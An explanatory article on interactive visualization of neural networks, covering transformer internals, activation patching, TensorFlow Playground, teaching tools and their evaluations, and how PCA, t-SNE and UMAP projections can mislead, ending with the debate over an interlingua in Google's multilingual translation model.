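# Interactive visualization as a tool for understanding neural networks

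## Neural networks and the ways of picturing them

Interactive visualization of neural networks turns the numbers inside a network into pictures that a viewer can explore and alter. A neural network is a program that maps an input, such as an image or a piece of text, to an output, such as a label or the next word. Programmers choose its layout, but an automatic procedure called training sets the numbers that determine its behaviour. There are often billions of these numbers, with no indication of what each one does. Engineers use visualization to find faults and choose between models, teachers use it to explain how networks operate, and researchers use it to work out how a particular network arrives at its answers. Research is the hardest of these uses to judge, because a clear, repeatable picture can still suggest a wrong account of what the network does.

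### Units, weights and training

The basic part of a network is the unit, a component that produces a number for each input. A simple unit, also called a neuron, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function *f*:

*a* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

The result *a* is the unit's activation. With five inputs, each 0 or 1, every weight at 1 and the bias at −2.5, the sum is positive when three or more inputs are 1 and negative otherwise. If *f* turns positive sums into 1 and negative ones into 0, the unit computes a majority vote. Units form layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the activations of the layer before. Networks for images often use convolutional channels, each of which applies one small set of weights to every patch of the image. A channel also counts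 as a unit.

Training starts from small random weights. The procedure runs the network on an example and measures the error with a loss function. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The procedure adjusts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats these steps many times. The loss usually depends only on the output, so training can end with any arrangement of weights that gives good answers, whether or not a person could understand it.

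The activations of a whole layer form a list of numbers, or vector. Hohman, Kahng and colleagues (2018) point out in *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* that if each unit is treated as one dimension of a space, an input becomes a point and all the usual tools for drawing high-dimensional data apply. An embedding is a vector that stands for an item such as a word or an image. Many pictures are drawn in the hope that items the network treats alike have embeddings that lie close together.

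### One sentence inside a transformer

Most language models use a design called the transformer. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) introduces newcomers to the inside of such a model with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a competent model continues with "Rome". The model first splits the text into tokens, which may be words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, whose weights anyone can download, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, so the four-word prompt becomes seven tokens.

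Each token then receives an embedding from a fixed table. In the standard account, which *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) follows, the model adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads and adds to. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) likens each of these streams to an addressable memory. Two kinds of component write to the stream: attention heads, which move information between positions, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small networks that work on each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream at any depth as the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream has hundreds of dimensions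 in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

At the last position of the prompt, the stream begins as the embedding of "in", which is the same in any text. Attention heads add information from earlier positions, including those of "Colosseum", so the vector comes to depend on the earlier words. A vector that depends on context in this way is called a context embedding. A final step, the unembedding, converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary and then converts the scores into probabilities, ideally with "Rome" the highest. The model applies this step at every position, so it also predicts what follows "The". Information flows only forward through the text, so the positions of "Colosseum" cannot draw on "in".

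A single attention head works in three steps. It computes a value vector *v*ⱼ = *W*ᵥ*x*ⱼ from the stream *x*ⱼ at each position *j*. For each position *i*, it forms the weighted sum *r*ᵢ = Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ, where the table of weights *A* is the head's attention pattern. It then multiplies *r*ᵢ by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream at *i*. Elhage and colleagues stress that *A*, which determines where information comes from, is separable from the matrices that determine what information moves. A drawing of *A* can therefore show that the head gives "Colosseum" most of the weight at the position of "in", but not whether it carried over the city, the age of the building or nothing useful for the answer.

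Elhage and colleagues also observe that layers read from the residual stream and write to it through linear maps, so one could rotate the whole space, and the matrices to match, without changing the model's behaviour. A bar chart of the stream's coordinates would then look very different. Since individual coordinates have no special status, researchers look instead for features, which are directions in activation space that they take to represent one property of the input.

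### What people draw, and what interaction adds

The most direct way to picture a network is to draw its weights. A Hinton diagram shows each weight as a box whose area represents the weight's size and whose colour represents its sign. *Preliminary Research*, a student project report from Worcester Polytechnic Institute, finds such diagrams compact but notes that they omit the wiring and that people misjudge areas more readily than lengths. In 1989, Wejchert and Tesauro's *Neural Network Visualization* presented the bond diagram, which does show the wiring. Circles stand for units, and triangles point from each unit to its neighbours, with longer triangles for larger weights. When Wejchert and Tesauro trained a small network on the majority vote, the final diagram had nearly equal triangles and one large disc for the threshold, matching the arithmetic of the five-input example. The method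 suits small networks, but in larger ones the lines cross so often that Hohman and colleagues speak of "hairball" visualizations.

Activations, unlike weights, change with the input, so they show how the network processes a particular case. A grid of coloured cells can show the activations of a few dozen units. For longer vectors people use a projection, which draws high-dimensional vectors in two or three dimensions. PCA (principal component analysis) keeps the directions along which the data vary most, while t-SNE and UMAP are designed to keep near neighbours together. All three discard information, and t-SNE can produce quite different pictures of the same data when its settings change. Attention patterns are easier to draw because they are already tables of weights between positions, which can be shown as a grid or as lines between words.

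Other pictures require further computation. Feature visualization synthesizes an image that strongly activates one unit by using an optimizer to adjust the pixels while the network's weights stay fixed. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) trace this line of work to the psychedelic images that Google researchers produced in 2015 and released as DeepDream. A feature dashboard instead collects the real inputs that most activate a unit or feature and shows them with related statistics. A probe is a small model trained to predict a property from activations, for example which country a text is about from the vector at "in", and its predictions can be plotted on a chart or a map. Because the probe is itself trained, some of the pattern in the plot may come from the probe rather than the network.

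An interactive figure lets the viewer make some of the choices that are fixed in a printed one, beginning with the input. Hohman and colleagues describe a three-dimensional picture of a digit-reading network in which the viewer draws a "5" by hand and sees the activations it causes. *Transformer Explainer* (2024) runs GPT-2 Small, an early language model, in the browser, where the user can move between blocks and attention heads and change the settings that control how the model picks its next word. Choosing inputs is useful for testing ideas as well as for teaching. Someone who suspects that a unit responds to wheels, for example, can check whether it also responds to a dinner plate, which has a similar shape. Filtering limits a crowded display to the relevant cases. Linked views show several aspects of one run together, as Wejchert and Tesauro already did with separate windows for the error,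 the output and the weights. Some tools also let the viewer change the network itself, such as TensorFlow Playground, which trains a small network live.

Interaction does not guarantee understanding. Lincroft and colleagues report an experiment by Zhao and colleagues that compared interactive explanations with static versions of the same content and with no tutorial. The interactive versions improved understanding of fairness, diversity and data representation, but scores on a fourth topic, language models, fell in every group.

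### Observation and intervention

Observation means reading a state of the network without changing it. Intervention means changing an activation to see the effect on the output. Lincroft and colleagues describe the difference as one between what a model represents and what it uses. If a probe recovers "Italy" from the vector at "is", the information is present in a form the probe can extract, but later layers may not use it.

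Ablation is an intervention that removes a component or a direction. Later layers still need a value in its place, so researchers may supply zero, the average over many inputs, or a value from another input. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) warns that the outcome depends on this choice, which papers often don't state.

Activation patching replaces an activation with the one from a run on a different input. For example, the experimenter first runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", which yields "Rome". A third run repeats the Colosseum prompt, but the experimenter inserts the stored Eiffel Tower activation at one layer and one position. If the answer changes to "Paris", the inserted activation was sufficient to change it in this context. Lincroft and colleagues demonstrated this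 effect on a slightly longer version of the prompt by inserting the layer-20 activation at "Tower". If the answer stays "Rome", the decisive information was elsewhere, or other positions held a second copy of it.

A successful patch shows that one replacement changed one output, but not that the network normally produces its answer by that route. *Size-Matched Nulls* cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which a patch changed behaviour through a dormant pathway rather than the one that carried the feature. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) therefore goes too far in crediting patching with "definitive causal claims". Patching can still test whether changing the state changes the answer, which reading the state cannot do.

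### From network diagrams to Distill

Hinton diagrams date from the 1980s, and by 1989 Wejchert and Tesauro, at IBM, were animating networks during training. Much of the later work involves Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, who came to neural networks from information visualization, the drawing of abstract data. Viégas first studied design, and Wattenberg studied mathematics and computer science. Harvard SEAS's *Trailblazing visualization experts to join Harvard faculty* dates their partnership to 2003. At IBM they built Many Eyes, which let people without programming skills upload data and make interactive graphics online. According to Viégas's profile at the MIT Media Lab, they left in 2010 to found a studio, Flowing Media, and Google acquired them three months later. *PAIR* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2017) announced Google's People + AI Research initiative, which was to study how engineers,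 experts in other fields and everyday users deal with AI systems. They joined Harvard in 2021 and 2022 and lead its Insight + Interaction Lab. According to his Berkman Klein Center biography, Wattenberg remains a part-time member of PAIR. He also worked on *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a paper about reverse engineering the computations inside networks.

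Carter and Olah (2017) launched the web journal *Distill* from Google, with support from OpenAI, DeepMind and others, to publish this kind of work. They argued in the journal that explanations and interactive diagrams are scientific contributions, and that no existing machine learning venue would publish them as such. Nielsen (2017), a member of the steering committee, hoped in *Distill* for articles that would let readers change a model, test a hypothesis and see the result at once. In July 2021 the editors suspended the journal for a year, and the hiatus became indefinite. They wrote in Distill (2021) that they no longer believed in their original theory, because open-minded institutions took good interactive articles seriously wherever they appeared and conservative ones remained unmoved. They thought the main obstacle was the labour and the rare mix of scientific and design skill that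 each article demanded. Volunteer editors had spent 50 hours or more on some early submissions, and several burned out.

People often draw inferences from pictures of neural networks without testing them, and Wejchert and Tesauro's paper already shows this problem. They drew the changing weights of two hidden units (units between input and output) as paths. The two paths matched or mirrored each other when training succeeded, but one usually veered off early when it failed. Wejchert and Tesauro inferred that some weights had taken the wrong sign at the start and that training could not correct them. They suggested that setting the initial directions by hand might improve learning, but did not report trying this. The same four questions apply to any picture of a network: what did people see, what did they infer from it, how did they test the inference, and how much of it held up?

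## TensorFlow Playground: training a small network in the browser

TensorFlow Playground is a web page where anyone can build a small neural network, train it and watch every unit change during training. Daniel Smilkov and Shan Carter made it at Google, with guidance from Viégas, Wattenberg and others. *Deep playground*, the Ecosyste.ms index entry for the code, dates the repository to April 2016. The networks have only two underlying inputs, so one picture can show nearly everything a unit does.

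The Playground's main forerunner was *ConvNetJS*, a JavaScript library that trains neural networks entirely in a browser tab. Andrej Karpathy wrote it as a PhD student at Stanford, and its repository dates to January 2014, according to Ecosyste.ms. One of its demos shows a network's predictions as colors behind red and green data points. The user changes the network by editing code in a text box, and a side panel shows how a layer transforms the plane, two units at a time. The Playground replaced the code with buttons and showed all the units at once.

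### What the screen shows

The page runs from data on the left to output on the right. Its source, Smilkov and Carter's *A Neural Network Playground*, lists six datasets. Four are for classification: a disc inside a ring, two clusters, two interleaved spirals, and the "exclusive or" (XOR) pattern. The other two are for regression, where the target is a continuous number. Each dataset has 500 points, according to *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. Every point has two coordinates, *x*₁ and *x*₂, which range from roughly −5 to 5 in the code. In the classification datasets, each point's target is 1 (blue) or −1 (orange). The user chooses how much noise to add and how many points to hold back from training for testing.

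The next column lists seven possible inputs: *x*₁, *x*₂, their squares, their product and their sines. The page labels these "features", but they are fixed formulas rather than directions in activation space. The hidden layers follow, and the user can add units to them or add whole layers. The user can also choose the function *f*, the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), and an optional penalty on large weights from menus.

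Each unit appears as a small box containing a heatmap. The heatmap covers a square of the plane centred on the origin, and the colour at each point shows the unit's activation there: orange for negative, pale grey near zero, blue for positive. In *Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks*, Smilkov, Carter and colleagues (2017) present these heatmaps as the new element in an otherwise standard network diagram. The lines joining the boxes represent weights, with thickness showing a weight's size and colour showing its sign. At the far right, a large heatmap shows the network's output with the data points on top, and hovering over any unit displays that unit's heatmap there instead. A graph above it plots training and test loss as training proceeds.

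The URL updates whenever a setting changes, so anyone can share a configuration by copying the link. Smilkov and colleagues used this to write lessons as a series of links, each of which opens the tool with preset settings and hides irrelevant controls.

Some explanations of the tool get even these few conventions wrong. The thickness of a line shows the size of a weight, and the strength of colour in the output map shows confidence, but Scientific American's *Unveiling the Hidden Layers of Deep Learning* took thickness for the confidence of a unit's prediction. The UMBC slides swap the two colours, as does one sentence of the tool's own help text, TensorFlow's *Tinker With a Neural Network Right Here in Your Browser*.

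### XOR on four points

Google's *dataset.ts* (2016), which generates the data, gives an XOR point the target 1 if *x*₁*x*₂ is zero or more and −1 otherwise. So blue points fill the upper right and lower left quarters of the square, and orange points fill the other two.

Suppose the user removes all the hidden layers and feeds in only *x*₁ and *x*₂. The output is then a single unit, which computes *s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* and passes it through a function such as tanh that keeps its sign. One point from each quarter is enough to show that no choice of weights will do. The blue points (2, 2) and (−2, −2) require

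2*w*₁ + 2*w*₂ + *b* > 0 and −2*w*₁ − 2*w*₂ + *b* > 0.

Adding these gives 2*b* > 0, so *b* must be positive. The orange points (2, −2) and (−2, 2) require

2*w*₁ − 2*w*₂ + *b* < 0 and −2*w*₁ + 2*w*₂ + *b* < 0,

and adding these gives 2*b* < 0. The bias can't be both. With the product *x*₁*x*₂ as its input, though, one unit is enough. The table compares a unit that reads the coordinates, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, and a unit that reads only the product, with a weight of 0.5 and no bias.

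| Point | Target | *s* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1 | *s* = 0.5*x*₁*x*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| (−2, −2) | 1 | −5 (wrong) | 2 |
| (2, −2) | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| (−2, 2) | −1 | −1 | −2 |

A unit that takes only the coordinates as input can get at most three of the four targets right, because its map always has a straight boundary with blue on one side and orange on the other. Training usually does worse. Near zero, the four targets pull each weight equally in opposite directions, so under a squared-error loss small weights shrink and the output drifts towards 0 everywhere. The lines thin out, the large map fades to pale grey and the loss curve flattens well above zero. The "Discretize output" checkbox can hide this failure because it colours every point full orange or full blue, however weak the prediction.

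When the user switches on the product *x*₁*x*₂ instead, the large map turns into a two-by-two chessboard, a thick blue line joins the input to the output, and the loss drops close to zero. That input's box already shows the same chessboard before training starts, so the user has supplied the solution and the network only has to give it a positive weight.

A hidden layer can build the pattern from the coordinates alone. One way is to use four units with the sums *x*₁ + *x*₂, −*x*₁ − *x*₂, *x*₁ − *x*₂ and *x*₂ − *x*₁, and to choose ReLU as *f*, which turns negative sums into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. The first two activations add up to |*x*₁ + *x*₂| and the last two to |*x*₁ − *x*₂|. If the output unit subtracts the second total from the first, the result has the same sign as *x*₁*x*₂ wherever the product isn't zero. For example, it is 4 − 0 = 4 at (2, 2) and 0 − 4 = −4 at (2, −2).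 On the screen, each of the four boxes would be blue on one side of a diagonal and pale on the other, with two blue lines and two orange ones leading to the output. Training may find a different arrangement, which would be visible in the maps.

Smilkov and colleagues show an oversized network in which several units in the first hidden layer already nearly match the final output pattern. They conclude that many of the other units in such networks have little effect on the outcome. They infer this from the picture, but a user can test it by clicking on each of a unit's outgoing lines and setting the weight to 0, which ablates the unit. If the output map and the loss barely change, that unit had little effect on the result.

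### Why two inputs make the difference

In these networks, the activation of a unit at any depth depends only on *x*₁ and *x*₂. Its heatmap therefore shows the unit's whole function, except for detail finer than a pixel and inputs outside the square, so a viewer can see directly that a unit separates the upper right from the lower left, without generalizing from a few examples.

Mapping a network's output across its whole input space quickly becomes impractical as inputs are added. With two inputs, a map of 100 by 100 cells takes 10,000 evaluations of the network, and a third input at the same resolution would raise that to a million. A small image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, and even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10²³⁶.

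One can still plot a unit with more than two inputs by fixing all but two of them, but the resulting slice depends on the values chosen for the fixed inputs. For example, if a unit computes *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃, its map is the XOR chessboard when *x*₃ is 1, the same chessboard with the colours reversed when *x*₃ is −1, and blank when *x*₃ is 0. All three pictures are accurate, but a person who saw only one would describe the unit wrongly. Pictures of larger networks can show only a selection of inputs, and what they suggest about a unit may not hold for the inputs left out.

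Smilkov and colleagues hoped that small "research playgrounds" might also yield insights for researchers, though they noted that new work often needs more data and computing power than a browser can offer. The tool's direct successors have mostly been for teaching.

### Later teaching tools

GAN Lab (2018) trains two competing networks in the browser: a generator that produces fake data points and a discriminator that tries to tell them from real ones. According to *NeuroViz* (Sharma and Rawassizadeh, 2026), GAN Lab draws both distributions as they change and shows the discriminator's boundary as a heatmap. CNN Explainer (2020) uses an already trained image classification network, and the viewer can open each convolution to see the arithmetic.

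*Transformer Explainer* draws the vectors inside GPT-2 Small as bands that flow from the prompt to the next word. Its designers describe the small heatmaps on these bands as illustrative symbols that show a vector's shape but not its meaning. The user learns much less from them than from the Playground's boxes, but can still type any prompt and watch the output probabilities change.

Three tools from 2026 address different gaps. NeuroViz also uses small networks, but it animates the training step that the Playground leaves out. Green pulses carry activations forward, red pulses carry the error back, and each weight changes only when the red pulse arrives. *AnimatedLLM* (Kasner and Dušek, 2026) is meant for people with no technical background. It plays back recorded runs of several open language models as animations, which allows larger models than a browser could run but limits users to prepared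 prompts. *ViT-Explainer* covers the vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and treats them as tokens. Hernandez, Fernández-Espinosa and colleagues (2026) reduced the usual grid, often 14 by 14 patches, to 3 by 3 so that every attention weight fits on the screen. They warn that the model then sometimes gets a dog's breed wrong, and that its attention may differ from that of a full-size model.

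### What learners gain

Most evaluations of these tools measure whether people like them. Smilkov and colleagues report that onlookers laughed and gasped as a network failed on the spiral dataset. Sharma and Rawassizadeh had 31 graduate students try seven tools for five to seven minutes each. NeuroViz scored 81 out of 100 for usability and the Playground scored 78, a difference that chance could easily explain, and the study did not test what the students had learned. Hernandez and colleagues had six participants, and Kasner and Dušek report only that reactions were generally positive at events for high school students.

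The evaluation of *Transformer Explainer* did measure knowledge. The researchers randomly assigned people who knew little about generative AI to use the tool, read a blog post or watch a series of videos, with the post and videos cut down to the relevant material. After up to 45 minutes of study, everyone took the same closed-book quiz of seven multiple-choice questions. The final sample was 90 people. The tool's users got 73.3% of the answers right, significantly more than the blog readers or the video viewers (*p* = 0.021 for each comparison, one-sided tests). The video viewers rated their understanding about as highly as the tool's users did, despite scoring lower.

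This is decent evidence that people learn more from the tool than from the alternatives in a single session. However, the designers excluded 38 of the original 128 participants, partly for failing questions specific to the resource they had studied, so the three groups may no longer have been comparable. The quiz came straight after the session and did not measure what people remembered later. A comparison with PatchLens by Lincroft and colleagues was inconclusive on knowledge.

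The larger experiment mentioned earlier, from *Thinking Like a Scientist* (Zhao, Michal and colleagues, 2025), had less encouraging results than its abstract suggests. Each of the 605 participants was assigned one topic and received an interactive article, a PDF or no tutorial. Before and after, they answered questions about realistic cases, such as a hiring system that ranks women lower. On data representation, the average score rose from 0.53 to 0.67 in the interactive group and from 0.46 to 0.58 in the no-tutorial group. After adjusting for earlier scores, Zhao and colleagues found no significant difference between the three conditions across the study. On questions about other topics, the interactive group did better than the no-tutorial group, but not significantly better than the PDF group.

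Scores on language models fell even among people without a tutorial, perhaps because the second test used new questions that were harder. Easier questions could also account for some of the gains on the other topics. Zhao and colleagues suggest instead that scores fell because language models work with probabilities and are harder to grasp, but this is less likely because it doesn't explain the drop among people without a tutorial. Participants who explored the interactive article on language models still became more confident in their own AI literacy, rating it 3.77 on average on a five-point scale, up from 3.56.

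## The Embedding Projector: high-dimensional data drawn in two or three dimensions

A heatmap can show everything that a unit in TensorFlow Playground does because the networks there have only two inputs. Embeddings often have hundreds of dimensions, so any flat drawing of them loses information. The Embedding Projector is a web tool from Google for making and exploring such drawings. In *Embedding Projector*, Smilkov, Reif and colleagues (2016) report that they first interviewed engineers and researchers at the company about their work with embeddings. These users wanted to check the nearest neighbours of an item, see the overall layout and its clusters, and find meaningful directions. Someone building a music recommender, for example, might check that the neighbours of "Stairway to Heaven" include "Whole Lotta Love" and not "Let It Go".

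### Neighbours, bookmarks and custom axes

The user uploads a table of labelled vectors or loads them from a model in TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library. Each vector appears as a point in a view that the user can rotate and zoom. Clicking on a point highlights its nearest neighbours and lists them with their distances. The tool finds these neighbours in the original space, so the user can check the projection against them. If the neighbours of a word lie scattered across the screen, the projection has misplaced some of them. The user can also isolate a group of points and project that group alone. A bookmark saves the current view, including the t-SNE coordinates, so that a colleague can open the same picture rather than rerun t-SNE, which may give a different one.

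To look for a meaningful direction, the user types two searches. The tool averages the vectors that match each search to get *c*₁ and *c*₂, and uses the difference *d* = *c*₂ − *c*₁ as an axis. It places each point *x* at *x* · *d* / ‖*d*‖ on that axis. In a collection of common email phrases, Smilkov and colleagues found a surprisingly regular relationship between phrases ending in full stops and those ending in exclamation marks.

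Such an axis always separates the averages of its two groups, because it runs from one average to the other. In high dimensions, it can make the groups look clearly separate even when both come from the same distribution. For example, if two groups of 20 points are drawn at random from the same standard normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions, their averages lie about 10 units apart. Each group has a standard deviation of only about 1 along the line between the averages, so the drawing shows two distinct clusters. The separation is evidence of a real difference only if points not used to build the axis also fall on the correct side.

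### PCA

Principal component analysis first subtracts the average vector from every point. It then finds the direction *u*₁, of length 1, that maximizes the variance of the *n* points along it:

(1/*n*) Σᵢ (*u*₁ · *x*ᵢ)²

The next direction, *u*₂, maximizes the same quantity among all directions perpendicular to *u*₁, and so on. A two-dimensional plot usually places each point at (*u*₁ · *x*ᵢ, *u*₂ · *x*ᵢ). The Projector computes the first ten directions and lets the user choose any two or three as axes.

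Eight points at the corners of a box, (±4, ±2, ±1), show what a two-dimensional PCA projection can leave out. The variances along the three axes are 16, 4 and 1, so PCA keeps the first two axes, which hold 20/21, or about 95%, of the total variance. But the drawing shows only four dots, because each dot covers two corners that differ only in the third coordinate. A network could base its answer entirely on that coordinate, and a reader couldn't tell from the drawing.

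PCA is an orthogonal projection, so distances between points can shrink but never grow. Two points that are far apart in the drawing are at least that far apart in the original space, but two points that overlap in the drawing may or may not be close together in the original space. PCA also gives the same result every time, apart from possible mirror images. Partly for this reason, *Embedding Comparator* (2019), a tool for comparing two sets of embeddings, uses it by default.

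### t-SNE, step by step

PCA is good at keeping dissimilar points apart. *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008) introduced a method designed to also keep very similar points together. It turns the distances between points into probabilities, both in the original space and in the drawing, and moves the drawn points until the two sets of probabilities agree as well as possible.

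For each point *x*ᵢ, the algorithm centres a bell curve of width σᵢ on the point and asks how likely *x*ᵢ would be to pick each other point as its neighbour:

*p*(*j*|*i*) = exp(−‖*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖*x*ᵢ − *x*ₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²), where the sum runs over all *k* ≠ *i*.

The user chooses a perplexity, and the algorithm searches for the width σᵢ that gives each point this value. Perplexity is 2 to the power *H*, where *H* = −Σⱼ *p*(*j*|*i*) log₂ *p*(*j*|*i*) is the entropy of the point's probabilities. Perplexity acts as an effective number of neighbours. For example, a point that spreads its probability evenly over 30 others has a perplexity of 30, while one with half its probability on one neighbour and a quarter on each of two others has an entropy of 1.5 bits and a perplexity of about 2.8. Van der Maaten and Hinton suggested values between 5 and 50. The algorithm then averages the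 two directions of each pair, so that *p*ᵢⱼ = (*p*(*j*|*i*) + *p*(*i*|*j*)) / 2*n*.

In the drawing, where the points have positions *y*ᵢ, a different curve converts distance into probability:

*q*ᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖*y*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖*y*ₖ − *y*ₗ‖²)⁻¹, where the sum runs over all pairs *k* ≠ *l*.

t-SNE measures similarity in the drawing with a Student t-distribution, the "t" in its name, which falls off much more slowly than a bell curve. The slow fall-off helps because a plane has less room than a high-dimensional space. In ten dimensions, 11 points can all be the same distance from one another, but in a plane only three can. A drawing that shows small distances accurately therefore has to place moderately distant points too far apart, and the t-distribution permits this. Before similarities are divided by their total, a bell curve exp(−*r*²) gives two points at distance *r* = 2 a similarity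 of 0.018, while the t-distribution gives the same similarity at a distance of 7.3. Wide gaps between clusters therefore come partly from the formula.

Finally, the algorithm starts with the drawn points in a small random cloud and moves them step by step to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly *q* matches *p*:

*C* = Σᵢⱼ *p*ᵢⱼ log(*p*ᵢⱼ / *q*ᵢⱼ)

The sum penalizes the two kinds of error differently. If true neighbours with *p* = 0.1 end up far apart, with *q* = 0.01, their term is 0.1 × log 10, or about 0.23. If distant points with *p* = 0.01 end up close together, with *q* = 0.1, their term is about −0.023. This second error is penalized only indirectly, because the values of *q* add up to 1 and a larger *q* for one pair leaves less for the others. So t-SNE gives priority to keeping neighbours together and little weight to large distances.

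### How UMAP differs

UMAP, introduced in 2018, first links each point to a fixed number of nearest neighbours, a setting that works much like perplexity. Each link has a strength *v* between 0 and 1, and each pair of points in the drawing has a corresponding strength *w*, which is higher the closer the two points lie. UMAP then reduces the cross-entropy, which for each pair is *v* log(*v*/*w*) + (1 − *v*) log((1 − *v*)/(1 − *w*)). The second term penalizes unlinked points that lie close together. t-SNE pushes such points apart by requiring all the *q*ᵢⱼ to add up to 1.

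Several comparisons published since the original UMAP paper contradict the common belief that UMAP also preserves the large-scale layout of the data. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) found in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* that researchers often cite the original paper for this belief. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021), a mathematical analysis of the method, gives no guarantee that UMAP plots are faithful and recommends confirming whatever they suggest with experiments.

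### Misreadings on data with a known shape

Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, ran t-SNE on artificial data so they could compare each plot with the known structure of the data. In one test they used two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, but the plots showed them at about the same size. This happens because *p*(*j*|*i*) stays the same when all the distances in a cluster and σᵢ are multiplied by ten. The algorithm adjusts σᵢ to give every point the same perplexity, so it removes differences in density by design.

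Distances between clusters can be just as misleading. Wattenberg and his co-authors plotted three clusters of 50 points each, with one pair five times as far apart as another. At low perplexities the clusters looked equally spaced. At a perplexity of 50 the layout was about right, and at 100 the spacing was right but one cluster looked much too small. When they increased the clusters to 200 points each, none of the perplexities they tried gave a good result. A point in a cluster of 50 has only 49 neighbours in its own cluster, so at a perplexity of 50 its bell curve must be wide enough to include points in other clusters, and the layout then reflects how far away those clusters are. In a cluster of 200, the curve can cover enough neighbours without extending beyond the cluster. Real data may contain clusters of both sizes, and then no single perplexity suits them all.

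Clusters can also appear in data that has none. The same article includes plots of 500 points drawn at random from one normal distribution in 100 dimensions. At perplexity 2 the points form striking clumps, because each point's position depends mainly on a couple of neighbours that are close by chance. Someone adjusting the perplexity in search of structure could mistake these clumps for real clusters. At perplexity 30 the points spread out evenly, which is a fair picture of such data.

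The shape of a group can also depend on the perplexity setting. In another test, a group of 75 points sat inside a second group 50 times more spread out. At perplexity 30 the plot showed a small group inside a larger one, but at 50 the outer group became a ring, which a viewer might take for a one-dimensional structure. For points along a knotted loop, two of five runs at perplexity 2 produced a circle and the other three produced different broken curves, while all five runs at perplexity 50 agreed. Repeated runs can therefore show that a plot is unstable, but they do not help with errors that every run shares, such as the equal cluster sizes.

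### The interlingua in Google's translation system

The best-known conclusion from the Embedding Projector concerns machine translation. In *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016) trained single networks to translate between several languages, with a marker at the start of each sentence to indicate the target language. The networks could also translate between two languages that had never been paired in training, which is called "zero-shot" translation. This raised the possibility of an interlingua, a representation of meaning that is the same in every language.

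In these networks an encoder reads the source sentence and a decoder writes the translation piece by piece. At each step an attention mechanism computes a vector of 1,024 numbers, which is a weighted sum of the encoder's activations. Johnson and colleagues collected these vectors from a model trained to translate between English and Japanese and between English and Korean. They took 74 sentences, each in all three languages, and translated every version into the other two. The 444 translations produced 9,978 vectors. They used t-SNE in the Embedding Projector to draw the vectors in three dimensions, with one colour for each of the 74 meanings.

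The plot showed well-defined clusters, each of a single colour. One cluster held only translations of a sentence about the altitude of the stratosphere, and when the researchers recoloured it by source language, it contained all three languages. In the abstract, they write only that their analyses hint at a universal interlingua, but in the conclusion they write that visual interpretation "shows that these models learn a form of interlingua representation".

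These clusters are more trustworthy than clumps in noise because the colours were assigned by sentence, independently of the plot. They indicate that vectors for one sentence in different languages tend to lie closer to each other than to vectors for the other 73 sentences. This is a weaker property than a common representation, since the languages could still occupy separate regions within each cluster. Some of the closeness may also come from shared text rather than meaning, since names, dates and numbers often look the same in all three languages. The stratosphere sentence, for example, contains "10km" and "50km".

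Johnson and colleagues also published an exception. They trained another model on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish, then had it translate directly from Portuguese to Spanish. In a plot of 153 sentences and 459 translations, many of these zero-shot translations formed a large region away from the translations in both trained directions, although others lay among them. To test whether this separation was related to translation quality, the researchers joined each translation's original vectors into a path through the 1,024-dimensional space. They measured the average distance between the path of a zero-shot translation and that of the same translation from a trained pair, and compared it with the BLEU score, which rates a translation by its overlap with a human one. The correlation was −0.42, so more distant translations tended to be worse, but distance accounted for only about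 18% of the variation in scores.

The translation scores are also evidence against a complete interlingua. With a larger model, direct translation from Spanish to Japanese scored 9.14 BLEU, compared with 18.00 when the system translated through English. If the model represented meaning identically in every language, direct translation should have scored much higher.

In *Investigating Multilingual NMT Representations at Scale*, Kudugunta, Bapna and colleagues (2019) examined the question with about 3,000 sentences, each available in 103 languages. They averaged the activations over each sentence and compared languages with SVCCA. This method keeps the directions that hold 99% of the variance in each set of activations, finds the linear transformations that make the two sets correlate as strongly as possible, and reports the mean correlation. The scores are computed directly from the activations,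 so they do not depend on a drawing.

Kudugunta and colleagues found that languages grouped by family, and even by branch within a family. Serbian and Croatian were each other's closest neighbours. Shared spelling cannot explain the match, because the data has Serbian in Cyrillic script and Croatian in Roman. In translation into English, the representations of the source languages became more alike towards the top of the encoder but remained "far from perfectly aligned". The representations of English sentences also differed depending on the target language. An interlingua should depend on neither the source nor the target language. The effect of the target language is less certain at the top layer of the encoder, where it disappeared when they compared individual tokens instead of sentence averages. They suspect that the token method caused this.

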